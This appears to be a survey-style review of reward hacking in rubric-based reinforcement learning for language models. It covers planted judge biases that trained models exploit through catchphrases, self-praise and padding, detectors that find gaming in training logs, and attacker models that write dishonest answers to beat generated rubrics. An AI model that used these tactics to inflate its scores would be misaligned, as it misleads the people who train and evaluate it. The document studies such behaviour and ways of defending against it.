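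Each ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token. Suppose ℓ is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it. The gap is −0.4, so a typical token is about 67% as probable without the rubric (*e*⁻⁰·⁴ ≈ 0.67). If further training raises ℓ without the rubric to −1.1, the gap narrows to −0.2 and the ratio rises to 82%. At a gap of zero, the model would be as likely to write these answers without the rubric as with it.

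The measure is useful because the model could already write good answers by the panel's standard when it saw the rubric. Before training, its medical answers scored 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge never raised the no-rubric score above 0.38. If the model is really improving, the answers it writes without the rubric should become more like those it writes with it. If it is instead learning phrases that only the training judge accepts, the gap should stop narrowing.

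That is roughly what happened. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap narrowed until about the middle of training, then stalled or widened again. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, it kept narrowing until the end. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, and its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than the correlations, because two curves that climb early and flatten later will nearly always correlate strongly.

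The answers written with the rubric in view kept scoring well throughout, so a decline in their quality doesn't explain why the gap narrowed. Answer length doesn't explain the pattern either. Medical answers grew more with the weak judge (to 4.1 times their original length) than with the strong one (2.8 times), yet the gap stalled with the weak judge.

In these runs, stopping at the right time would have improved the panel's score only slightly. Across the three model sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training-judge score lost 0.45 to 1.81 points of the panel's score (out of 100), while choosing the one with the smallest gap lost at most 0.13. Using the gap also assumes that the rubric describes a good answer. If a rubric rewards padding, the gap will keep narrowing as the model learns to pad.

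### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which errors a judge makes, and several usually affect scores at once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a test environment, CHERRL, that has a known bias planted in its scoring. One judge grades the answer against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge checks only for the feature that the bias favors, and adds 0.5 to the score if the feature is present. An answer worth 0.6 that has the feature therefore scores 1.1, while a perfect answer without it scores 1. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges.

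The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench. Each run had a bias towards one of four features: certain words or phrases (such as "empower" on one dataset and "feel free" on the other), a rigid three-part format, a warm closing phrase, or self-praise, such as a final remark that the answer fully meets the user's needs. They dated the start of gaming to the step by which the bonus had clearly separated the total score from the rubric score and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. Because the thresholds for these two conditions are arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most frequent result.

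| Task and bias | Gaming starts at step (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, favoured words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct, warm closing | never | – | – |
| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, favoured words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
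| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench, format | never | – | – |

The models exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features in the other two runs were too rare on those tasks. Replies to formatting instructions rarely end with good wishes, and reinforcement learning can only reward a feature once the model produces it.

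The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among good and bad answers in the first 60 steps. A value of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones. The researchers argue that models discover a bias sooner when the feature is already more common in good answers, because training on the rubric itself then makes the feature more common. The six runs fit this fairly well, but a follow-up test doesn't. With a bonus of 0.3, favoured words on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the VerInstruct format (0.79 against 0.88), yet gaming started much earlier (step 133 against step 316). The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0, despite the researchers' claim that the pattern holds for every bonus size.

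Once a model had found a bias in the judge, the favoured feature usually spread quickly through its answers. On HealthBench, the share of answers containing favoured words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The three-part format was the exception. Its share took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference. The format seems to have been hard for Qwen3-4B to write. When asked for it directly, the model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features.

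All six gamed models scored lower on their own task than a model trained without a planted bias, which scored 33.3 on IFBench (the test used for the VerInstruct models) and 47.4 on HealthBench. The untrained model scored 31.7 and 42.8. Every gamed VerInstruct model scored below the untrained model, but the HealthBench models that used favoured words or warm closings still scored above it. Self-praise lowered scores the most on both tasks, although it took the longest to emerge during training.

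Planted biases are simpler than the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued. A planted bias gives the same large bonus on every prompt, and the model can earn it without attempting any criterion. Real over-crediting depends on the criterion and may add only a few points per prompt, so a model might exploit it more slowly or in less obvious ways.

### Finding gaming in the training logs

Wang and colleagues knew roughly when gaming began in each run, so they tested whether other systems could find that point from the logs. The logs contained the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate rubric score or the bonus. They built a detection agent that compares early and late answers, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down when it became common. They compared this agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with simple monitors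 that looked at 16 evenly spaced steps in isolation.

| Detector | Total error over the six runs | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 steps | 0 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 steps | 0 |
| Claude Code, four different models | 198 to 420 steps | 0 |
| Simple monitors, with and without scores | 217 to 300 steps, in the runs they caught | 3 |

The best detector was off by 82 steps on the VerInstruct format, where gaming emerged gradually, and by about 8 steps on average in the other five runs. It cost roughly five cents per run. Showing a simple monitor the total scores didn't help it catch more runs.

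The agent with Qwen3.5-397B placed the start of self-praise on HealthBench within one step of the reference, but misidentified the problem as a formatting template. Someone acting on that report might have changed the rubric's formatting criteria without addressing the self-praise.

All six test runs contained gaming, so the results don't measure false alarms. The two runs in which the model never found the bias would have been an obvious way to test for them. Catchphrases and self-praise are also easy to count in a log. An answer that meets only half of a compound criterion has no such phrases to count, so a detector would have to check the answer against the criterion, and the training judge had already failed at that task.

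## Can a model game a rubric that is applied correctly?

A model can game a correctly applied rubric if the rubric leaves out something that matters. The model can raise its score by adding content that meets the criteria while getting worse at what they omit, even if the judge gets every verdict right. A stronger judge can't fix this, because there is no wrong verdict to correct. The best evidence is a medical training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which frontier models preferred the trained model's answers with the rubric and the untrained model's answers without it. It is less clear whether people would also prefer the untrained model's answers.

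### Paying for the measurable part of a job

Economists described the same problem in human work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills to teach the basic skills on the test. Similarly, factory workers who earn a fixed amount per piece may neglect quality or the care of their machines.

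In the model, an employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured results. Suppose that a test measures basic skills exactly and nothing measures higher-order thinking. The best bonus rate for basic skills is then

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2 \times \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, respectively. The fraction is positive if effort on one makes effort on the other harder for the teacher, for example because both use the same hours, and negative if it makes the other easier.

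If *B*₁ is 10, *B*₂ is 8 and the fraction is 0.5, the best bonus is 6. If *B*₂, the value of higher-order thinking, rises to 20, the best bonus falls to 0. If *B*₂ is 8 and the fraction is −0.5, the best bonus is 14, because rewarding basic skills then also encourages higher-order thinking.

Suppose a builder will do some work for a fixed wage and can divide it between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which the homeowner can't. Any bonus for finishing on time draws all of the builder's effort away from care, so if a careless job is worthless, the best contract is a flat wage with no bonus.

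This argument only partly applies to language models, which have no working hours to divide. Adding material to meet the listed criteria can still make an answer worse on unlisted qualities, because each added sentence makes it less concise and each added claim could be false. Other unlisted qualities might improve along with the listed ones. For example, a model that learns to explain the bleeding risk from warfarin may also get better at recognizing that risk in questions whose rubrics don't mention it.

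The economists' remedy of a smaller bonus has no simple counterpart either, because halving every score leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

### Criteria compliance

A similar effect can occur in students. Torrance (2007) argued in *Assessment as learning?* that explicit objectives, criteria and feedback can come to dominate learning in post-secondary education and training, and used the phrase "criteria compliance". For example, a student might add a paragraph on a method's limitations because the criteria mention limitations, without having thought about whether the method works.

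The evidence is mixed. In *Transparency in Assessment*, Jönsson and Prins describe research suggesting that explicit criteria may improve students' performance, reduce their anxiety and help them manage their own learning. Whether criteria help or harm probably depends on how much of the subject they cover and on what students do beyond meeting them.

In rubric-based training, a model usually sees the prompt but not the rubric, so it can't tailor its answer to that rubric. It can still learn which features tend to earn high scores across thousands of rubrics.

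### The same judges, with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this in the medical run that used GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two training judges. For 500 prompts, the three reference judges compared the untrained model's answers with the final trained model's, both with and without the rubric. Without the rubric, the judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and scored five qualities from 1 to 7 before giving an overall score.

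The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows the scores they gave without the rubric and the changes on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
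| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The same three models made both comparisons, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal. Each of the three judges preferred the untrained model, with rates ranging from 68% to 73% of prompts.

Knowing which answer the rubric favored barely helped predict which one the judges would choose without it. On 432 prompts, neither comparison ended in a tie. The judges without a rubric chose the untrained model on 82% of the prompts where the rubric favored the trained model (304 of 373) and on 86% of those where the rubric favored the untrained model (51 of 59). The kappa between the two sets of preferences is 0.02, compared with 0.21 on HealthBench.

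The size of the drop in quality still depended on the training judge. As rated by GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and by 0.95 when GPT-OSS-120B was. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Some of the remaining drop may also come from judge errors, since GPT-OSS-120B still over-credited some answers. Training with the reference panel as the judge would test the rubric more cleanly, but it would be expensive.

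### More to include than to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance between presence and absence criteria. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. On HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

| What the criterion checks | Type | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
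|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Names particular items | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specific | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

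Disclaimers improved most, which makes sense for a model that can't see the rubric, because advice to consult a healthcare provider fits almost any medical question.

Overall, the share of presence criteria met rose by 14.9 percentage points, and the share of absence criteria met fell by 2.0. After weighting, the first change raised the score by 13.4 points and the second lowered it by 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only about 4 points, and its net gain would still have been large.

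One row does not fit this explanation well. The model met slightly more of the criteria that forbid errors, although the judges without the rubric gave it lower marks for factual correctness. The rubrics averaged about 26 criteria, and the judges graded all of them in one call, so they may not have checked every claim. If so, some of the gaming still depended on judge errors.

Rubric writers find it easier to list required content than possible faults, because they can usually get the required content from a good reference answer. The possible faults are endless, and some appear only after training has changed the model. A narrow absence criterion, such as one against inventing eligibility rules for a treatment, is easy to check but covers little. A broad one, such as "contains no incorrect medical statements", covers more, but the judge has to check every claim in the answer, whereas for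 a presence criterion it only has to find one passage.

### How true but irrelevant statements raise a score

Suppose someone writes a new rubric for the warfarin question from a thorough reference answer. A short answer tells the user to go to hospital and explains the bleeding risk. A padded answer says the same and adds three true facts about warfarin.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
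|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to seek urgent medical care | 6 | met | met |
| Explains that warfarin raises the risk of bleeding in the skull | 4 | met | met |
| Says that warfarin works by blocking vitamin K | 3 | not met | met |
| Says that people on warfarin need regular blood tests | 3 | not met | met |
| Advises eating a steady amount of leafy vegetables | 2 | not met | met |
| Contains no incorrect medical statements | 2 | met | met |
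| Score | | 12/20 = 0.60 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

Every verdict is correct, but none of the added facts helps someone who may be bleeding inside her skull. If the padded answer also made a false claim about vegetables, it would still score 18/20, or 0.90.

A model can raise its score by adding facts without knowing which ones the rubric lists. Suppose each extra fact has a 10% chance of meeting a new criterion worth 0.1 of the score, and a 5% chance of being false. Twenty extra facts then add 0.20 on average. There is a 64% chance that at least one is false, but the answer can fail the correctness criterion only once. If that criterion is also worth 0.1, the average loss is about 0.06.

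After the first false claim, further ones don't lower the score unless another criterion covers them. The untrained model met only 36.2% of the criteria that forbid errors, so many answers would have had no points to lose on those criteria even at the start of training.

### More claims or more careless claims?

During training, the average answer in Mahmoud and colleagues' study grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To see what accompanied this growth, the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training. Hard prompts tend to produce both low scores and more errors, so comparing answers across prompts can hide a link between higher scores and false claims.

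Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation of 0.525), make more claims (0.439) and make more false claims (0.204). But the number of presence criteria met was not correlated with the share of claims that were false (−0.008). This suggests that these answers made more false claims mainly because they made more claims overall.

The judges were supposed to score factual correctness by the number of false claims, giving a 5 for one or two, a 3 for three or four, and a 1 for five or more. If 5% of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims has one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 60 has three errors and gets a 3. The number of errors matters to patients, since a single one can be dangerous. But the drop of 0.85 points doesn't show that a larger share of the model's claims were false.

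These correlations also don't establish that presence criteria caused the longer answers, since scores and length both rose during training. To test this, researchers would have to change the rubric and retrain the model.

### What the judges were told to value

The judges without a rubric still had a prompt much like a general rubric, which described five general qualities and what different scores meant. It penalized padding under both conciseness and relevance. It also told judges to prefer a short, accurate answer to one that lists many items and gets several wrong. That advice is sensible, but it builds in a preference against the kind of answer that training had produced.

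Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Eat Your Precision* how much such a prompt can matter. They trained several models with different rewards and compared each with the untrained model. One of the trained models won 20.7% of comparisons under Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt and 88.6% under a prompt from another study. Its answers averaged 6,748 characters, nearly three times the untrained model's 2,432.

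Ryu and colleagues don't report the second prompt's results for a model trained with the standard rubric reward. This leaves real doubt about the earlier study's 78.4% preference for the untrained model. In that study, the trained model's answers were shorter than 6,748 characters.

The damage in their own run with the standard reward is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. The run used the same starting model and medical training prompts, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the training judge. The trained model won only 3.1% of comparisons under the original prompt. Its completeness score rose from 4.83 to 5.34, but conciseness fell from 5.58 to 1.14 and factual correctness from 4.90 to 3.77.

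Answers averaged 9,195 characters, probably close to the 2,000-token limit. In one published example, the model answers a question about coughs and allergies, signs off with "Stay well!", and then covers the same medicines again under new headings. Few readers would want such an answer, but a rubric that doesn't penalize repetition gives the model no incentive to stop.

A poor training judge is an unlikely explanation. On 40 test answers, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's verdicts on criteria correlated more closely with those of three frontier models than GPT-OSS-120B's did (0.719 against 0.606). But the test was small and used answers from the untrained model.

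### Giving absence criteria more weight

If the imbalance in weights causes the damage, increasing the weight of absence criteria should reduce it. Ryu and colleagues tried this and found little benefit:

| | Standard weights | More weight on absence criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against the untrained model, medical test set | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Wins against the untrained model, HealthBench | 7.1% | 6.3% |
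| Average length, medical test set | 9,195 characters | 9,106 characters |

This is evidence that the weights are not the only problem. A rubric can't penalize a fault that it doesn't list, whatever its weights. For example, a larger penalty for inventing eligibility rules does nothing to discourage repetition. Adding new penalties is a different remedy from changing the weights.

The experiment isn't decisive, however. The training judge chose the new weights while grading each answer. Its instructions allowed it to set them several times higher than the rubric's highest weight, but the paper doesn't report how far it raised them. The judge also treated a criterion as an absence criterion if any part of the criterion forbade something, so some of the extra weight may have rewarded added content.

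A clearer test would vary only the absence criteria's share of the weight, set in advance at perhaps 10%, 30% and 50%. If conciseness and accuracy improved steadily as the share rose, the imbalance would be a likely cause. If they didn't, the next thing to test would be the faults missing from the list.

### What a human comparison would add

Mahmoud and colleagues had experts check the judges' verdicts on the criteria, but they didn't ask people to choose between the trained and untrained models' answers. Physicians could make that comparison without knowing which model wrote which answer. They would pick the answer they would rather a patient received, and mark false claims and missing information separately.

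If physicians preferred the untrained model, the rubric would have rewarded a real loss of quality. If they preferred the trained model, the instructions to value brevity would probably have misled the judges. The separate marks would help if physicians disliked the length but valued an added warning. Patients should also take part, because a physician can find the important sentence in a long answer more easily than a worried patient can.

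Human evidence from a different task is more favorable to rubrics. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts usually preferred the trained model's research plans overall, despite some loss of clarity and feasibility. But the study's reward penalized long plans, which prevented much of the growth in length seen in the medical runs.

### Would better rubrics prevent it?

Language models wrote the rubrics in both medical studies, so the imbalance might partly reflect how those models write rubrics. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria gave faults more weight than the models did, but presence criteria still carried about three-quarters of the total weight.

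The trained model also did less badly on HealthBench prompts. Without a rubric, judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts where neither comparison tied, compared with 82% on the original test set. A likely reason is that answers grew less on HealthBench prompts, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues say the milder effects are consistent with HealthBench's better balance, but that balance can't explain this difference, because the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and these judges didn't see them. To find out whether physicians' rubrics prevent the damage, researchers would have to train a model on them and repeat the comparison.

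A model can also game a correctly applied rubric when the rubric itself rewards a false answer. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question required an exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. One criterion in Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full marks for answering "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant zero probability. A second model, which saw the rubric and tried to maximize its score, gave that answer. The judge followed the rubric and gave it 100 out of 100, but gave only 36 to an honest answer that said the evidence provided no such probability.

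The researchers also tested rubrics based on certificates, which list the claims that the evidence does and doesn't permit. All 45 of these rubrics scored the honest answer higher than any dishonest one. The same certificates determined which answers counted as dishonest, so this result is less impressive than it looks. It still suggests that a rubric can reward honest answers to these questions if its writer knows what the evidence supports.

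## Can models write reliable rubrics?

Models can write rubrics that raise a trained model's benchmark scores, but developers should test those rubrics before trusting them. In a stress test by Qin and colleagues, an attacker beat between 8% and 26% of generated rubrics, depending on the model that wrote them, with answers that the evidence didn't support. Attacking and repairing a rubric before training helps. Dropping criteria on which judges disagree can also bring scores closer to those people give, but neither method catches every kind of error.

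### How RubricHub produces its criteria

Rubric-based training uses tens of thousands of prompts, and each one needs its own criteria. HealthBench's physicians wrote about ten criteria per conversation. At that rate, 110,000 prompts would need more than a million criteria, so developers have language models write them.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, built a collection of about that size, covering medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat. Their procedure has four steps:

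1. **Draft.** A model reads the prompt and a reference answer and writes criteria. The reference answer keeps the criteria from becoming generic, and a list of principles tells the model, for example, to check one thing per criterion and give each a weight.
2. **Merge.** Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, write separate drafts. A model then combines them, removes duplicates and settles conflicts.
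3. **Harden.** A model studies two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria that separate an excellent answer from an exceptional one, much as Zhang and colleagues did in *Chasing the Tail*.
4. **Filter.** The researchers remove entries with abnormal lengths or formatting errors.

Merging the drafts takes some judgement. For the warfarin question, one draft might include "sends the user to an emergency department" and another "tells the user to see a doctor today". Keeping both would give credit twice for nearly the same advice, but the model merging them has to decide whether an ordinary appointment is enough. The filter wouldn't detect a wrong decision, because it checks only length and format.

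To see what each step adds, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on medical prompts with rubrics from successive versions of the procedure:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| One model's direct draft | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Adding principles and reference answers | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Adding drafts from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
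| Adding harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every step helped, but the simplest rubrics already produced 38.1 of the 43.4 points gained on HealthBench. Much of that 38.1-point gain probably came from the model learning to answer questions at all, since it started with no instruction training.

The researchers also rewrote Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics for the same questions. Training with the new rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. Newer models wrote the new rubrics, so the procedure may not account for all of the gain. The old rubrics also had pitfall criteria whose wording could reward an omission.

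### Correct verdicts on doubtful criteria

Li and colleagues compared judges with people on 940 generated criteria. Kappa was 0.58 for a judge with 7 billion parameters and between 0.74 and 0.80 for judges with 30 billion or more. This is good agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion, but it doesn't show that the criterion is correct. If a criterion demanded the wrong dose of a drug, people and judges could still agree perfectly on which answers gave that dose.

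More worryingly, Li and colleagues trained without negative criteria. Including these criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, a drop they attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on such items. They also report a drop on LLMEval-Med, from 75.3 to 74.2, but elsewhere they give 79.5 for what appears to be the same positive-only run, a discrepancy of 4.2 points compared with a reported drop of 1.1.

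Removing penalties from a rubric makes it easier to apply but also easier to game. Mahmoud and colleagues used medical rubrics from RubricHub that put little weight on absence criteria. Their model's HealthBench score rose even as judges without a rubric came to prefer the untrained model's answers. In the *RubricHub* study, Li and colleagues' best medical model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5 at 67.2, but that score doesn't rule out the same problem. Their chat model rose from 5.2 to 74.4 on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, but they trained a separate model for each field, so this result is weak evidence about the medical one.

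### Stress-testing rubrics with unanswerable questions

*ImpossibleRubrics*, the source of the ivermectin example in the previous section, tests whether a generated rubric rewards dishonesty. Qin and colleagues collected 169 questions that call for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without any hint that the question is unanswerable. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an attacking answer, meant to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to grade both this answer and a prepared honest one, and Opus 5 checks the attacking answer against the question's certificate of permitted claims. The rubric fails if the attacking answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

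On the 150 questions in the main test, failure rates ranged from 8% for rubrics by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how often rubrics by three of the eleven models failed on each kind of question, with 25 questions per row.

| Why the question has no honest direct answer | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is too thin | 52% | 60% | 60% |
| Credible sources conflict | 16% | 24% | 24% |
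| It demands a complete list that has no clear limit | 0% | 16% | 12% |
| No document supports a claim it assumes | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| Other evidence undercuts the apparent support | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| Its premise is false | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More than half of the failures occurred where the evidence was thin. These models seem to notice when a document contradicts the question, but when evidence is missing, they often supply a definite answer and award points for it. People can make similar mistakes when they write the certificates. An early certificate about vitamin D accepted "No, it does not reduce mortality" as honest, although the evidence was too weak to support either a yes or a no.

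The failure rates are uncertain because they depend on which model checks the certificates and on chance differences between drafts of a rubric. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the attacks and the scores fixed and changed only the checking model, the failure rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 hard questions, and on 27 of those questions some of the rubrics failed and others did not.

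The comparison with the honest answer also has very little effect on the rate. Across 2,100 recorded cases, the attacker's answer violated the certificate 522 times, and in 514 of those it scored at least as high as the honest answer. Nobody had written the honest answer to suit the rubric, so nearly any tailored answer could beat it. The rate therefore mostly measures how often the attacker made a false claim while trying to score well. Comparing the attacker's answer with an honest answer also written to score well would show more clearly whether dishonesty earns extra points under the rubric.

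The researchers added a sentence to the instructions asking for rubrics that reward faithful handling of the evidence, which helped somewhat. On the 45 hard questions, failures fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was statistically significant, and it wouldn't be after correction for three comparisons.

On the same questions, a generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers failed 64% of the time, and rubrics written by seven of the eleven models failed more often. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which false claim to make. They may be right, but the comparison is biased against generated rubrics because the researchers chose questions on which at least two of three generated rubrics had failed.

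Without an attacker, the rubrics did much better. Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard questions without seeing the rubric, and the researchers picked the one that scored highest. On 5 questions, all five answers were dishonest, so no rubric could have helped. On the other 13, the highest-scoring answer was always honest. Over all 18 questions, 28% of the rubric-based picks were dishonest, compared with an expected 44% for random picks. Training lies between these two tests because the model gets far more than five attempts but doesn't read the rubric and plan an attack.

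### Attacking the rubric before training starts

Researchers can also use attacks to improve a rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria and criteria that are too vague. In the paper's simplest example, an answer says that Paris is the capital of France and lies in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives this answer full marks.

The RubricArmor method starts with a rubric that a model wrote from the prompt alone. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion while failing the task, along with a description of what is wrong with it. If the answer gets full marks, a second judge, which never sees the rubric, checks whether the fault is real and serious. A repair model then edits the rubric. The edit is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. The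 loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted edit.

The researchers measured rubric quality by counting how often a rubric gave the higher score to the answer already known to be the better of a pair. Ties earned half credit. The figures are averages over nine sets of pairs.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct draft | 70.1% |
| TICK checklist | 71.0% |
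| *Chasing the Tail* refinement | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor, describing faults without writing an answer | 71.7% |
| RubricArmor, writing an answer without deliberate faults | 72.8% |
| RubricArmor, full method | 77.1% |

Extra rounds of editing are unlikely to explain the whole gain, given the results of the two partial versions. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the method mostly replaced weak criteria rather than adding new ones. But some of the gain may come from solving the problem better, because many of the pairs concern maths, code or factual questions, and the repair model must write the needed facts into the criteria. On JudgeBench, the gain was 11.5 points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics but only 0.9 with GLM-5.1, whose direct drafts already scored 85.4%.

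Yang and colleagues then trained three small models with GRPO on 2,000 everyday prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with Arena-Hard adjusted for style and AlpacaEval for length:

| Rubrics used in training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 53.5 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Direct draft | 54.1 | 30.2 | 29.6 |
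| *Chasing the Tail* refinement | 55.0 | 31.9 | 30.0 |
| RubricArmor | 56.6 | 33.6 | 32.2 |

RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and general benchmark. The adjustments for style and length make it less likely that the models merely learned to write more. HealthBench-Hard is also a useful check, because physicians wrote its criteria and the training prompts weren't medical. But some gains are small. For Qwen3-4B, RubricArmor beat a direct draft by 0.7 points on AlpacaEval, and the table has no error estimates.

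The study doesn't compare the training judge's score with a stronger judge's as training proceeds, so it doesn't measure gaming directly. It describes the benchmark results as indirect evidence. Repairing the rubric can't fix a training judge that gives answers too much credit.

### Dropping disputed criteria

A cheaper check is to see whether judges agree on a criterion and drop it if they don't. The strictest rule keeps a criterion only if every judge gives the same verdict on every answer. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, show why this throws away too much. If *K* judges each make independent mistakes at rate ε, a criterion survives a test on *M* answers with probability

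$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)^K + \varepsilon^K\right]^M$$

With three judges, a 5% error rate and ten answers, that is about 21%. Nearly four-fifths of perfectly clear criteria would go.

CalibratedRubric instead estimates how often the judges will be unanimous:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1 + \text{answers with unanimous verdicts}}{2 + \text{answers tested}}$$

If three judges applying a criterion agree on eight of ten answers, its estimated agreement rate is 9/12, or 0.75, and the criterion stays if that rate meets a chosen threshold. On JudgmentBench, a legal benchmark, this filter raised kappa with human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743 without using human labels to choose the criteria. The filter requires at least three judges.

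Han and Kim also used disagreement between judges to find weak criteria, but rewriting those criteria didn't detectably bring scores closer to human scores. Dropping weak criteria can raise agreement even when rewriting them doesn't. Suppose a rubric has eight clear criteria, on which judges match a physician 95% of the time, and two vague ones, on which they match 60% of the time. Overall agreement is 88%. Dropping the vague pair raises it to 95% without changing any verdicts. Rewriting them raises agreement only if the new wording leads judges to interpret them as the physician does. If it leads judges to a different interpretation and agreement on those two falls to 40%, overall agreement drops to 84%.

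Filtering works because verdicts are often more likely to be wrong when judges disagree. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a unanimous verdict is right 98% of the time, while a two-to-one majority is right only 80% of the time. Rewriting a criterion, however, requires knowing its intended meaning, which disagreement doesn't reveal.

Judges sometimes disagree even when a criterion is clearly worded. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a rubric that required a clear statement that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. Two judges gave very different ratings to an answer that argued overriding it could be justified. The study set aside about a quarter of its 25,600 training answers because the judges disagreed, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those. Rewriting a criterion that is already explicit wouldn't make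 a lenient judge stricter, and dropping it would raise agreement but lose a good criterion.

The filter also keeps any criterion that all the judges misread in the same way, and it leaves a gap wherever it removes a criterion. If the disputed item is the only one about bleeding risk, removing it improves agreement on the rest of the rubric, but a model trained on that rubric can then leave the risk out of its answers without losing points.

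Chen and colleagues also drop criteria that barely separate the systems under test, since an item that every system meets can't help to rank them. On one group of financial tasks, reaching a target correlation took 49 criteria chosen this way, compared with 131 chosen at random. Dropping such criteria is sensible for a benchmark but risky for a training reward. Before training, almost every answer may avoid repeating itself, so a criterion against repetition looks useless. It becomes important once the model learns to repeat itself because longer answers score higher.

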